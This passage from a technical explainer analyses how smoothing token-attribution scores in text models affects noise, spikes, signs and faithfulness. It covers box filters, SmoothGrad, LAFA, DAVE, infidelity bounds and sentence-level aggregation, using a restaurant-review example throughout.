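Positive and negative scores cancel during smoothing only if they keep their signs. Some tools use only magnitudes, because they take absolute values or compute scores as norms. Smoothing the absolute scores of the review with the width-3 box filter gives 0.257 for "not" and 0.260 for "bad", the two highest values in the map. The smoothed map correctly marks the phrase as important to the model, but no longer shows that one word raised the output and the other lowered it.

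Taking absolute values after smoothing gives 0.057 and 0.060, because the positive and negative scores have already offset each other. A tool that colours tokens by strength alone can therefore make "not bad" the brightest part of the review if it takes absolute values first, or nearly the dullest if it smooths first.

One can avoid both problems by smoothing the positive and negative scores separately and displaying both. "Not" then gets 0.157 on the positive side and −0.100 on the negative side. These still add up to 0.057, but a reader can see that the window contains opposing effects. However, the display is busier because each token needs two colours, and the scores still spread onto neighbouring tokens.

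### Noise, spikes and blocks

The case for filtering rests on noise. Suppose each raw score is a true value plus an independent error with standard deviation $s$. The smoothed error is a weighted sum of independent errors, so

$$\text{sd}(\text{smoothed error}) = s\sqrt{\sum_k h_k^2}$$

A box filter of width $w$ sets every weight $h_k$ to $1/w$, which reduces the standard deviation of independent noise in the token scores from $s$ to $s/\sqrt{w}$. A nine-token box therefore cuts the noise to a third. No other kernel of the same width whose weights sum to 1 reduces it further.

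Now suppose that the true map has a single spike of height $a$ with zeros around it. After the box, the spike has height $a/w$. Its height in units of noise goes from $a/s$ to

$$\frac{a/w}{s/\sqrt{w}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{w}} \cdot \frac{a}{s}$$

so it stands out less by a factor of $\sqrt{w}$. A block of $w$ equal scores does the opposite. Its centre keeps the full height $a$ while the noise shrinks, so it stands out more by $\sqrt{w}$.

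If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, a nine-token box filter reduces a single-token spike of 0.45 from 4.5 standard deviations, which is easy to see, to 1.5, which could be mistaken for noise. The same filter raises a run of nine tokens scoring 0.10 each from one standard deviation to three. For a run of $m$ equal scores no longer than the window width $w$, the filter multiplies the ratio of score to noise by $m/\sqrt{w}$. A width of 9 therefore leaves this ratio unchanged for a run of three and makes shorter runs harder to see.

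Other kernels trade these effects differently. All the kernels here have width 5:

| Kernel | Share of a spike's height kept | Share of noise kept | Spike relative to noise | Block of five relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Box | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| Triangular | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 1.87 |

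The triangular and Gaussian kernels reduce noise slightly less but keep much more of the spike, so they are the safer default for text in which a single word may matter. All of these kernels still make the spike less distinct. The best signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a known shape comes from a matched filter, a kernel with that same shape. For one isolated token, the matched filter has width 1, which means no smoothing.

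Sharpening a smoothed map does not restore the original ranking. *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026), which ranks pieces of an image by relevance to discard some, runs a 3×3 Gaussian filter over the relevance scores and notes that this lowers the peaks. It then raises the smoothed scores to a power to increase contrast. For positive scores, this changes the gaps but not the ranking. In the review, it could make the smoothed "was" stand out even more, but it could not move "not" back to the top.

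The $\sqrt{w}$ rule assumes that the errors are independent. A Shapley sampler that uses the same random orders for all tokens produces scores that always add up to the same total, so if it overestimates one token's score, it must underestimate at least one other. If the errors of the eleven tokens are equally large and equally correlated, the correlation between any two is −0.1. The width-3 box then leaves 52% of the noise instead of 58%.

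A filter can leave most of the noise in removal scores. Suppose a chatbot's answers are random and someone estimates the output on the full text, $f(x)$, only once. The error in that estimate shifts every token's score by the same amount, so averaging neighbouring scores cannot remove it. If the runs are equally noisy, the width-3 box leaves 82% of the noise's standard deviation.

If the scores have no random error, as with a gradient computed once from fixed inputs, the filter provides none of these gains but still shrinks the spike by a factor of $w$.

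### Patterns that a filter inverts or erases

The spike and the block are two special cases. A more general description treats the raw map as a sum of waves running along the text, where a wave of frequency $\omega$ advances by $\omega$ radians per token. (This is not the frequency in the theorems about gradients.) Averaging three neighbouring points of such a wave gives

$$\frac{\cos\omega(i-1) + \cos\omega i + \cos\omega(i+1)}{3} = \frac{1 + 2\cos\omega}{3}\,\cos\omega i$$

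The filter keeps the wave's frequency and multiplies its height by $(1 + 2\cos\omega)/3$, the frequency response of the width-3 box. This multiplier is 1 for a constant map ($\omega = 0$), 0 for a pattern that repeats every three tokens ($\omega = 2\pi/3$), and −1/3 for a pattern that alternates from one token to the next ($\omega = \pi$).

A negative multiplier inverts the pattern. If the scores run 0.30, −0.30, 0.30, −0.30, the average around each 0.30 is −0.10 and the average around each −0.30 is 0.10, so every token away from the ends gets the wrong sign. A weaker form of this effect appears in the review, where the smoothed score for "bad" is slightly above the smoothed score for "not".

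Choosing a wider box does not solve the problem. At width 5, the alternating pattern keeps its sign, with a multiplier of 1/5, but a pattern that repeats every three tokens is inverted. The width-3 triangular kernel has the response $(1 + \cos\omega)/2$, which is never negative, and it reduces the alternating pattern to zero. No triangular kernel inverts a pattern, because applying one is equivalent to applying a box twice, which squares the multiplier. A Gaussian's response is also positive, apart from small ripples if one cuts off its tails too early.

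Where the response is zero, the filter erases a pattern completely, so two very different raw maps can have the same smoothed map. Add 0.40 to the first token of the review, subtract 0.40 from the second, leave the third alone, and repeat to the end:

| The | service | was | slow | but | the | food | was | not | bad | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | −0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.37 |

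These scores also add up to 0.10, and the width-3 box with zero padding produces exactly the same smoothed map as before. (With mirrored edges, only the two end scores would differ.) Yet "slow" had no effect in this version, and "bad" counted in the restaurant's favour. Someone who has only the smoothed map cannot tell which of the two models produced it. A tool that smooths its display should therefore keep the raw scores available to readers.

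### Peaks as spans

There is one question that a box-filtered map answers exactly. Away from the ends, each smoothed score is the sum of a span of $w$ tokens divided by $w$, so

$$\max_{\text{spans of length } w} \sum_{i \in \text{span}} \phi_i = w \cdot \max_i \tilde{\phi}_i$$

where the maximum on the right runs over windows that lie wholly inside the text. Finding the best contiguous span of a fixed length and finding the peak of the box-filtered map are the same calculation. In the review, the peak of 0.197 at "was" corresponds to the span "food was not", whose scores add up to 0.59. As a statement about those three tokens together, the number is correct. It misleads only when a tool prints it as the score of "was".

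The highest-scoring span need not be a phrase, though. "Food was not" scores highest because it ends before "bad". The highest-scoring span of length 5, "but the food was not" (0.64), also ends before "bad". Any search for high positive sums will tend to split a negated phrase if its two words have opposite signs.

Searching for the highest-scoring span also requires choosing a span length. If the search ranks spans of any length by their average, no span can score higher than the highest-scoring token, so the search returns the highest raw score. Ranking by sum can select a very long span, especially when most scores are positive. Rationale selection, which picks out a passage as the evidence for a prediction, requires the same choice.

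### Searching a text for salient phrases

*Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2023) uses filters to choose which words to mention when turning an attribution into a sentence such as "The words X and Y are most important". The method slides a window along the text and applies masks of zeros and ones to the scores inside it, but does not replace any scores.

Their "span search" uses a centred run of ones with an odd length, which is a box kernel without the division. Their "convolution search" also allows gaps between the ones. It tries every mask of ones and zeros except those that select nothing, a single token or the whole window, which leaves 25 masks for a window of five. In the review, a mask of 1, 0, 1 over "food was not" selects "food" and "not", with a total of 0.57, and skips "was", which therefore gets no undeserved credit. Neither search needs padding,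 because the windows stay inside the text.

One of two rules then decides whether a snippet is salient enough. The simpler rule divides the snippet's total score by its length to get a "saliency per word" and compares this with the average score of the most salient tokens in the text. The other adds a threshold based on the standard deviation of the scores. The program pools the best candidates from both searches with the top single tokens, joins neighbouring ones into longer spans, and fills a sentence template with the spans that cover most of the total attribution. Feldhus and colleagues argue that people can interpret the resulting explanation more easily than a list of the top tokens, "at the cost of a lower coverage".

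An automated test gives an idea of the cost. They trained a second language model, T5-large, to guess the prediction of the classifier under study from the selected words alone:

| Words given to T5 | Film reviews (IMDb) | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution search | 86.08% | 91.73% |
| Span search | 89.08% | 87.16% |
| Top five tokens | 92.38% | 92.54% |
| Final template, combining all three | 94.26% | 91.94% |

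The top five tokens beat both searches on both datasets. On film reviews the combined template did even better, but it includes high-scoring single tokens. When T5 also received the full text, both searches beat the top five by less than half a percentage point. The test measures how well the words predict the classifier's answer, not how removing them affects the classifier. It still suggests that requiring neighbouring tokens can discard useful information.

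The evidence on whether people find the result easier to read is mixed. Ten participants with a background in computational linguistics rated explanations on a seven-point scale. For ease of understanding, the templates scored 4.67 on film reviews, against 4.35 for ordinary heatmaps. On news topics, the templates scored slightly lower than the heatmaps, at 4.90 against 5.02. The templates differ from the heatmaps both in choosing longer spans and in using sentences instead of colours, and no participant saw a plain list of top tokens, so the ratings can't separate the two effects.

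### A box filter in citation software

LACAI's *Saliency-based Citation*, a code repository at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (commits from June 2024 to February 2025), applies a box filter directly to token scores. The software adds citations to a language model's answer by finding the parts of the source documents that influenced each sentence. It uses positive scores to add citations and negative scores to warn that a document conflicts with the answer.

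The repository offers two ways to compute the scores. One is a variant of gradient times input. The other hides seven prompt tokens at a time, in windows that overlap by two tokens, and measures how much less likely the answer sentence becomes. Each token's score is the average effect of the windows that contain it. The program can then run a box filter with zero padding over the scores before it searches for high values, but this filter is off by default.

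Hiding seven tokens together is also a kind of smoothing, but it measures their combined effect. In the earlier example of credit divided between tokens, removing "not" alone lowered the model's output by 0.95 and removing "bad" alone lowered it by 0.20, while removing both lowered it by only 0.15. Averaging the two single-token scores gives each token 0.575, for a total of 1.15. Hiding the pair together gives the correct combined effect of 0.15, which no filter could have recovered from the single-token scores.

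One script in the repository runs the window-hiding method with filter widths from 1 to 20 on answers to questions from ELI5, a dataset of requests for simple explanations. Comparing these widths could show how much smoothing helps on text, but the repository has no published results or link to a paper, and no publication appears to report the comparison.

The results would need careful interpretation for three reasons. The way the windows overlap already gives the unfiltered scores flat steps of two or three tokens, so a narrow filter only softens the edges of the steps. A filter of even width cannot be centred on a token, and PyTorch, which does the filtering, takes the extra token from the right, shifting every peak half a token to the left. The evaluation code checks whether the cited documents support the answer, so the width that gave the best citations might still describe the model's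 dependence on individual tokens badly.

The filter also affects the threshold step that follows it. The program measures how many standard deviations each score's size lies above the average, and in its automatic mode the cut-off rises from 2 towards 5.4 as the scores become more evenly spread. Smoothing spreads the scores more evenly, so it can raise the cut-off while lowering the peaks. When a token passes, the program extends the passage by seven tokens on either side, so a single spike becomes a readable passage of about fifteen tokens even with the filter switched off.

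### Smoothing the labels instead of the scores

Extending a passage around a spike is one of several ways to tidy highlighting without averaging. Two recent examples come from work on hallucinations, which are unsupported statements in a model's output. The scores in this work measure how suspect a token is, not how much it influenced an output, but isolated high values cause the same problem.

In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) model hidden token labels instead of using a moving average. They assume that each token is either supported or hallucinated, and that neighbouring tokens share a label with probability 0.993. They use this assumption and the raw scores, which they treat as probabilities, to compute how likely each token is to be hallucinated given all the scores in the answer.

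This lowers spikes much more than a box does. For one token to have a different label from its neighbours, the label has to change twice, which the assumption makes about 20,000 times less likely than no change. If the neighbours are clearly supported, a lone token with a raw score of 0.99 drops to about 0.005, whereas a width-3 box would leave it at about a third. But roughly a dozen consecutive tokens at 0.7 are enough to outweigh the low probability of two label changes, and the edges of the resulting span stay fairly sharp.

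This assumption is reasonable for hallucination detection, because human annotators mark whole spans and the method is meant to match their labels. Furumai and colleagues report that smoothing improved detection. Attributions, however, are not meant to match labelled spans. There is no reason to expect the neighbours of a word that influences a sentiment model to be influential too, so smoothing could erase a correct spike at "slow".

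*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) uses a milder rule. It marks every token whose score passes a threshold, then merges marked segments if the gap between them is small enough. On the review, a threshold of 0.10 marks "service", "food" and "not". Bridging one-token gaps joins the last two into "food was not" and leaves "service" on its own. The rule never removes a marked token, even an isolated one, and it does not change the underlying scores. However, it also highlights "was", which has a raw score of 0.02, so a tool that merges segments needs to show which tokens passed the threshold themselves.

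## Averaging over altered copies of the input

Researchers also use "smoothing" for a method that does not mix a token's score with those of its neighbours. Input-perturbation smoothing makes many slightly altered copies of the text, scores the same token in each copy and averages the results. The score of "not", for example, is averaged only with other scores of "not". Most of the evidence for the method's benefits comes from images.

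### SmoothGrad on a text

The standard method is SmoothGrad, which *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced for image classifiers. To use it on text, one looks up the token embeddings, adds random Gaussian noise to every dimension of every embedding, runs the model on the result and computes the gradient. One then repeats this with fresh noise and averages each token's gradients over the $N$ copies:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_{e_i} f\big(e + \epsilon^{(k)}\big), \qquad \epsilon^{(k)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

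The average $g_i$ is a vector. In *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) turn it into a score by summing the squares of its components. Like taking a norm, this loses the sign. The order of averaging and squaring matters. If a component of the gradient is 1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, averaging first gives 0 and squaring first gives 1.

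Each copy needs one forward and one backward pass. Zhang and colleagues tried 10, 25 and 50 copies and settled on 25, which takes 25 times as much computation as a plain gradient. SmoothGrad can also average attributions from other gradient methods. With 25 copies and 25 integration steps, smoothed integrated gradients need 625 gradient calls.

The noise level is harder to carry over from images. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives the usual setting as a $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the difference between the image's largest and smallest pixel values. Embeddings have no such fixed range, and small changes in each dimension add up. In a model with 768 dimensions per token, such as BERT-base, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ moves each embedding a distance of about 2.8. Whether that is a small change depends on how far apart the model's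 token embeddings are.

Noise can also produce invalid inputs. In images, it pushes some pixel values outside the permitted range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats this as a source of extra noise in the map, with a share of up to 12.6%. In text, a noisy embedding almost never matches the embedding of a real token, so SmoothGrad averages a language model's behaviour almost entirely over invalid inputs.

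### What the averaged gradient describes

Averaging the gradient over noise gives the gradient of the averaged function:

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\nabla f(x + \epsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[f(x + \epsilon)\big]$$

SmoothGrad computes exact gradients for a blurred version of the model. This blurred model is the surrogate behind the explanation gap that Mehrpanah and colleagues measured on images. The blur can help where the model is locally flat. In the toy network with the flat stretch, the plain gradient at $x = 2$ is 0. With $\sigma = 1$, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives 0.16, still well short of 0.5, the average slope between the baseline and the input. The blur can also remove real variation in the model's gradient. *SmoothGrad* leaves open whether the visual noise in plain gradients "reflects an underlying truth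 about how networks perform classification".

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) analyses SmoothGrad together with a variant of LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs on perturbed inputs. With Gaussian noise and enough samples, the slopes of the best linear fit equal the average gradient, so the fit is another way to compute SmoothGrad's scores. SmoothGrad therefore has the lowest possible infidelity if the interventions are Gaussian nudges with the same $\sigma$. If the interventions are vanishingly small, the plain gradient is best. Masking a token is neither kind of intervention, so neither result shows which method better predicts its effect.

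### When smoothing lowers infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, where the infidelity measure comes from, extend SmoothGrad to any explanation $\Phi$ and any kernel $k$:

$$\Phi_k(x) = \int \Phi(z)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

Here $z$ is a complete input near $x$, and $k(x,z)$ is its weight in the average. A Gaussian kernel applied to gradients gives SmoothGrad. The proofs also need the weights to add up to 1 and to depend only on the difference between $z$ and $x$.

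Their first theorem concerns sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most $r$:

$$\text{SENS}(\Phi, x) = \max_{\lVert y - x \rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(y) - \Phi(x) \rVert$$

The sensitivity of the smoothed explanation at $x$ is at most the average sensitivity of the original explanation around $x$, but it may be higher than the original sensitivity at $x$. In the toy network, the plain gradient is 0 everywhere between 1.5 and 2.5, so with $r = 0.5$ its sensitivity at 2 is 0. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$ rises from 0.16 at 2 to 0.31 at 1.5, so its sensitivity at 2 is 0.15.

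Low sensitivity is easy to achieve, since a map that gives every input the same constant scores has none. The second theorem is more useful because it concerns infidelity. Let $\Delta_I(x) = f(x) - f(x - I)$ be the observed effect of a perturbation $I$. Then

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \text{INFD}(\Phi, z)\, k(x,z)\, dz$$

with

$$C_1 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[(\Delta_I(z) - \Delta_I(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[(I^\top \Phi(z) - \Delta_I(x))^2\big]}, \qquad C_2 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}_I\big[(\mathbb{E}_z[I^\top \Phi(z) - \Delta_I(x)])^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[(I^\top \Phi(z) - \Delta_I(x))^2\big]}$$

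where $z$ follows the kernel around $x$. $C_1$ is small if the same perturbation has nearly the same effect on neighbouring inputs, compared with how badly the neighbours' scores predict the effect at $x$. $C_2$ is never above 1, and it is small if the neighbours' prediction errors have different signs and cancel.

The proof requires $C_1 < 1/4$, not $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.71) as the paper states, because the fraction in front of the integral must be positive. For the bound to show an improvement, $C_2$ must also be below $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$, which is 0.6 when $C_1$ is 0.04. Even then, the comparison is with the average infidelity around $x$. Yeh and colleagues expect this to be very close to the infidelity at $x$, but the theorem does not guarantee it for any particular input.

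Their experiments used 200 perturbed copies per image and averaged the results over 50 images:

| Images and method | Sensitivity, plain → smoothed | Infidelity, plain → smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST digits, integrated gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

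The gains were large on handwritten digits and much smaller on ImageNet photographs. Smoothing was also far from the best option, since an explanation computed directly to minimise infidelity scored 0.51 on the digits.

In a separate test, SmoothGrad's better infidelity did little to help human readers. Sixteen people tried to work out from a map whether a classifier relied on a picture or on its caption. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients and 50% with SmoothGrad, about what guessing would give. With the explanation that minimised infidelity, they were right 88% of the time.

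### Robustness at the cost of faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove for SmoothGrad that an explanation method may become less faithful as it becomes more robust, meaning that its explanations change less when the input changes slightly. They argue that this trade-off holds for any model and support the claim with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

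Both results can hold, because Yeh and colleagues give conditions under which smoothing helps, while Tan and Tian show that it can do harm. Yeh and colleagues observed both effects in one experiment on MNIST. As they increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

Which gradient is more accurate also depends on the size of the change to the input. Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, that depends only on $a$ in some narrow bands and only on $b$ in the bands between them. At $a = 20$, $b = 11.9$, the function equals 16 and its gradient is $(1, 0)$, so $b$ appears irrelevant. Yet raising $b$ by 4 raises the function by 2. With very wide smoothing, the gradient becomes about $(0.5, 0.5)$, which correctly predicts that increase. But the smoothed gradient also predicts an increase when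 $b$ rises by only 0.05. The function does not change over that small step, as the plain gradient predicts.

Researchers also measure faithfulness in different ways. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, find that SmoothGrad makes image maps more stable when the training data change but lowers their fidelity, especially as the noise increases. They measure fidelity as closeness to the plain gradient, as the explanation gap does, so smoothing can only reduce it. The plain gradient can itself be wrong under the measure in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, identify this as a general problem, since papers often use the same term for different quantities.

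Tan and Tian also prove that a robust model has robust explanations "for free". Yeh and colleagues' digit experiments, which compared an ordinary network with one trained to withstand adversarial changes to its input, are consistent with this. For gradient times input, using the robust network cut sensitivity from 2.32 to 0.21 and infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Adding SmoothGrad then lowered infidelity only to 0.35. Retraining changes the model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

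### Similar sentences instead of noise

Zhang and colleagues replace noise with real text. Tokens are discrete, so there is no slightly altered version of the word "slow". Their method, LAFA, instead looks for similar texts in the dataset, using distances between the model's own hidden representations. It computes gradient scores for every token in those texts and adds a share of them to the scores in the original:

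$$\phi_i^{\text{LAFA}} = \phi_i + \lambda\, \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{T_j} \sum_{k=1}^{T_j} \phi_{j,k}\; k(e_i, e_{j,k})$$

$M$ is the number of similar texts, $T_j$ is the length of text $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the smoothing. The kernel $k(e_i, e_{j,k})$ now compares two word embeddings. In its simplest form, it is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose there is one similar review of ten tokens, in which "slow" scores 0.50. With $\lambda = 1$, the score of "slow" in the original review rises by 0.05. Because Zhang and colleagues use squared gradients, this version of LAFA can raise a score but never lower it.

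They tested it on BERT models that identify relations between named entities, and on a DistilBERT sentiment model:

| Method | Entities, NYT10 (AUC) | Entities, WebNLG (AUC) | Sentiment, SST-2 (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.949 | 0.670 | 0.441 |
| Gradient times input | 0.953 | 0.713 | 0.456 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.960 | 0.664 | 0.484 |
| LAFA | 0.958 | 0.724 | 0.494 |

The AUC measures how well the scores separate the words that name the entities from the other words, and 0.5 is chance. The correlation measures how closely the scores match human ratings of how strongly each word expresses sentiment. Both therefore measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

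The similar sentences also contributed little to the sentiment result, because LAFA ran on top of SmoothGrad and most of the improvement over plain gradients came from SmoothGrad's noise. In a preliminary test on 100 sentences, adding LAFA to plain gradients changed the correlation from 0.457 to between 0.454 and 0.458, depending on which layer of the model supplied the distances.

A third experiment tested faithfulness more directly. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT to predict computer prices from product descriptions, then masked the highest-scored tokens in 200 descriptions and measured the error in the new predictions. Masking the tokens that LAFA scored highest produced the largest error at every proportion from 5% to 50%. Product descriptions suit the method unusually well because similar computers share features such as memory size. Zhang and colleagues warn that uninformative neighbours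 can make the scores misleading.

The LAFA paper also argues that the method stays faithful because the similar texts come from the model's training data. This is not convincing, because similar texts can reveal what a model usually relies on, but the model may treat one review differently. If it ignored "slow" in this review and relied on it in similar ones, LAFA would still raise the word's score.

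### Shifted and rotated images

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, average over altered images to explain vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process the patches as tokens. Gradient maps of these models often show the patch grid as well as the object. The method starts by writing each layer as an input-dependent linear operator, $F(X) = L(X)\,X + B$, whose derivative has two parts:

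$$D F = L(X) + \big(D L(X)\big)\, X$$

The first part holds the operator fixed, which in an attention layer means holding the attention weights fixed. The second part describes how the operator changes with the input. DAVE discards the second part because it can change sharply under tiny shifts in the input, even though it is part of the model's true gradient.

DAVE then makes 50 copies of the image with small random shifts, rotations of up to 20 degrees, occasional mirror flips and added noise. It computes the first part for each copy, reverses the shift, rotation or flip so that the pixels line up again, and averages:

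$$\text{DAVE}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau, \epsilon}\Big[\tau^{-1}\big(W(\tau(X + \epsilon))\big)\Big] \odot X$$

$W$ is the combined operator for the whole network, $\tau$ is the spatial change and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch grid stays in place while the image moves under it, so grid artefacts land on different pixels in each copy and partly cancel.

In one test, Wróbel and colleagues tiled four images of different classes and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the correct image. On ViT-B/16, DAVE scored 60.2%, SmoothGrad 34.3% and gradient times input 32.7%. On three other vision transformers, SmoothGrad stayed within 1.5 percentage points of gradient times input, so noise alone made little difference for these models. They show the effect of each of DAVE's steps only in example images, without separate scores. When they deleted pixels from the least important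 upwards, the classifier's confidence held up longest with DAVE.

Many of the alterations used on images have no counterpart in text. One can rotate a photograph slightly and then rotate the resulting attribution map back, but reordering a sentence can change its meaning.

### Why this does not justify averaging neighbours

Wróbel and colleagues correctly describe averaging over Gaussian noise as convolution with a Gaussian kernel. But that convolution runs over the space of possible inputs, not along the positions within one input, so it does not necessarily make the scores of "not" and "bad" more alike.

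A linear model's gradient is the same for every input, so SmoothGrad returns the original gradient, however jagged, and remains exactly faithful. Suppose the restaurant review's raw scores came from a linear model and each one was the exact effect of removing that token. Their infidelity for single-token removals would be zero. The width-3 box filter, by contrast, would raise it to 0.042, close to the 0.044 of a map that gave every token a score of zero, so filtering would remove nearly all the map's value for predicting single removals.

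The argument for averaging neighbours is stronger for images. If a model treats all positions alike, the next pixel's score equals the score this pixel would get if the whole image were shifted by one pixel. Averaging neighbours then amounts to averaging over shifted images, and an image shifted by one pixel is usually almost identical to the original. But shifting the review by one token puts "bad" where "not" was, and removing the word at that position now has the opposite effect. If the raw scores are exact for each shifted copy, the numerator and denominator of $C_1$ are equal, so $C_1$ is 1. This is far above the limit of 1/4, so the theorem does not support the filter.

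## Averaging within phrases and sentences

A fixed-width kernel mixes scores across clause boundaries. To avoid this, a tool can average only within a phrase, a clause or a sentence, so that the window stops where the unit of language stops. If $s$ is one of these spans and $|s|$ is its number of tokens, every token $i$ in $s$ gets the same score:

$$\tilde{\phi}_i = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{j \in s} \phi_j$$

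This filter needs no padding and keeps the total of every span. The width-3 box changed the total of the restaurant review's second clause from 0.37 to 0.21, whereas averaging within the clause leaves it at 0.37. Complete scores therefore stay complete, and the map's predictions about removing whole clauses don't change. However, all differences within each span disappear, so "not", "bad" and "the" all get 0.053.

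The choice of boundaries matters a great deal, as the review's own scores show:

| Unit | Tokens | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service | 2 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| was slow | 2 | −0.39 | −0.195 |
| but | 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| the food | 2 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| was not bad | 3 | 0.17 | 0.057 |
| . | 1 | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| First clause | 4 | −0.27 | −0.068 |
| Second clause | 7 | 0.37 | 0.053 |
| Whole sentence | 11 | 0.10 | 0.009 |

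Averaging within phrases keeps "not" and "bad" together and leaves "slow" clearly visible. Averaging within clauses still separates the complaint from the praise. But the review is a single sentence, so averaging over the sentence gives every token 0.009 and makes the review look almost neutral.

### Sums and means

By their sums, −0.27 and 0.37, the second clause looks stronger than the first. By their means, −0.068 and 0.053, the first looks stronger.

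The sum estimates the effect of removing the whole clause. The mean is the effect per token, so it depends on how wordy the clause is. Suppose the reviewer had written "but, to be fair, the food was not bad", and the five extra tokens (counting the commas) all scored zero. The sum would still be 0.37, but the mean would fall to 0.031. A tokenizer that splits words into more pieces lowers the mean in the same way.

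The mean is the better guide when there is space or time for only twenty words of a long document, because it picks out the passages with the most effect per word. It also suits highlighting. If a tool colours all seven tokens of the second clause at the mean of 0.053, the colour adds up to the clause's total of 0.37. Colouring each token at 0.37 would add up to 2.59 and make long clauses look far too important, at least to a reader who takes in the coloured area as a whole.

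Among sentences that the model ignored, noise tends to push short ones to the top and bottom of a ranking by mean, and long ones to the top and bottom of a ranking by sum. If each token's score has an independent error of 0.10, the mean of a 4-token sentence has an error of 0.05 and the mean of a 25-token sentence has an error of 0.02. For sums, the errors are 0.20 and 0.50.

*Reading Citations from Attention* compares averaging token weights with summing them. It picks one of a language model's attention heads, the components that weight earlier tokens as the model writes the next one, and uses those weights to find the source sentences behind each clause of an answer. In its worked example, two relevant tokens each have a weight of 0.3. The mean is 0.30 if they make up a whole sentence, and 0.12 if they are part of a five-token sentence whose other tokens have no weight. The sum is 0.60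 in both cases.

On LongBench-Cite, a test of long-document question answering with citations, Qwen2.5-7B had a citation F1 of 82.7 with sums and 77.4 with means. F1 combines recall (how many statements have adequate citations) and precision (how many citations are relevant), and both were higher with sums. But GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported the answer, not whether Qwen2.5-7B depended on them. Attention weights are also never negative, so many tiny weights can add up to a large sum in a long sentence. Signed scores have this problem to a lesser degree.

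### Adding up token scores or removing the sentence

A tool can score a sentence by adding up its token scores, or by removing the whole sentence and measuring how the model's output changes. The two methods can give very different results.

A toy fraud detector outputs 1 if a message contains "voucher" or "password", and 0 otherwise. In the message "Your account is closed. Send a voucher and your password.", removing either word alone doesn't change the output, as with the repeated "awful" earlier. Every token therefore has a removal score of zero, so the second sentence's sum and mean are also zero, and smoothing the scores with any kernel still gives zero. But removing the whole second sentence changes the output from 1 to 0.

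Shapley values handle this message correctly. They give the two words one half each, which adds up to 1. But now add a third sentence, "Never share this password." The message has three trigger words, two in the second sentence and one in the third:

| How the score is computed | Second sentence | Third sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one token at a time and add up | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the sentence | 0 | 0 |
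| Add up the tokens' Shapley values | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Compute Shapley values with sentences as the units | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Keep only this sentence | 1 | 1 |

Both Shapley rows are complete, since each adds up to 1, but the first splits the credit among trigger words and the second among sentences that contain one. *TokenShapley* (2025), which attributes a language model's answers to passages in its context, uses the first rule by summing token values over the passage and over the answer. The sum over the answer follows from the linearity of Shapley values, but the sum over the passage is a choice, and it generally differs from the value the passage would have as a single unit.

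Removing one sentence at a time misses both sentences here, because either is enough on its own. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), which traces an AI agent's actions back to earlier text, deals with such cases by adding two scores. One measures how much less likely the action becomes without the sentence, and the other how well the sentence supports the action by itself. In the toy example, the second score would show that either sentence is sufficient.

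Direct removal also requires a decision about what to put in the gap. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) fills it with every possible word and weights each by its probability in context. For two missing tokens, the output becomes

$$p(y \mid x_{-i,j}) = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} p(y \mid x_{-i,j}, a, b)\; p(a, b \mid x_{-i,j})$$

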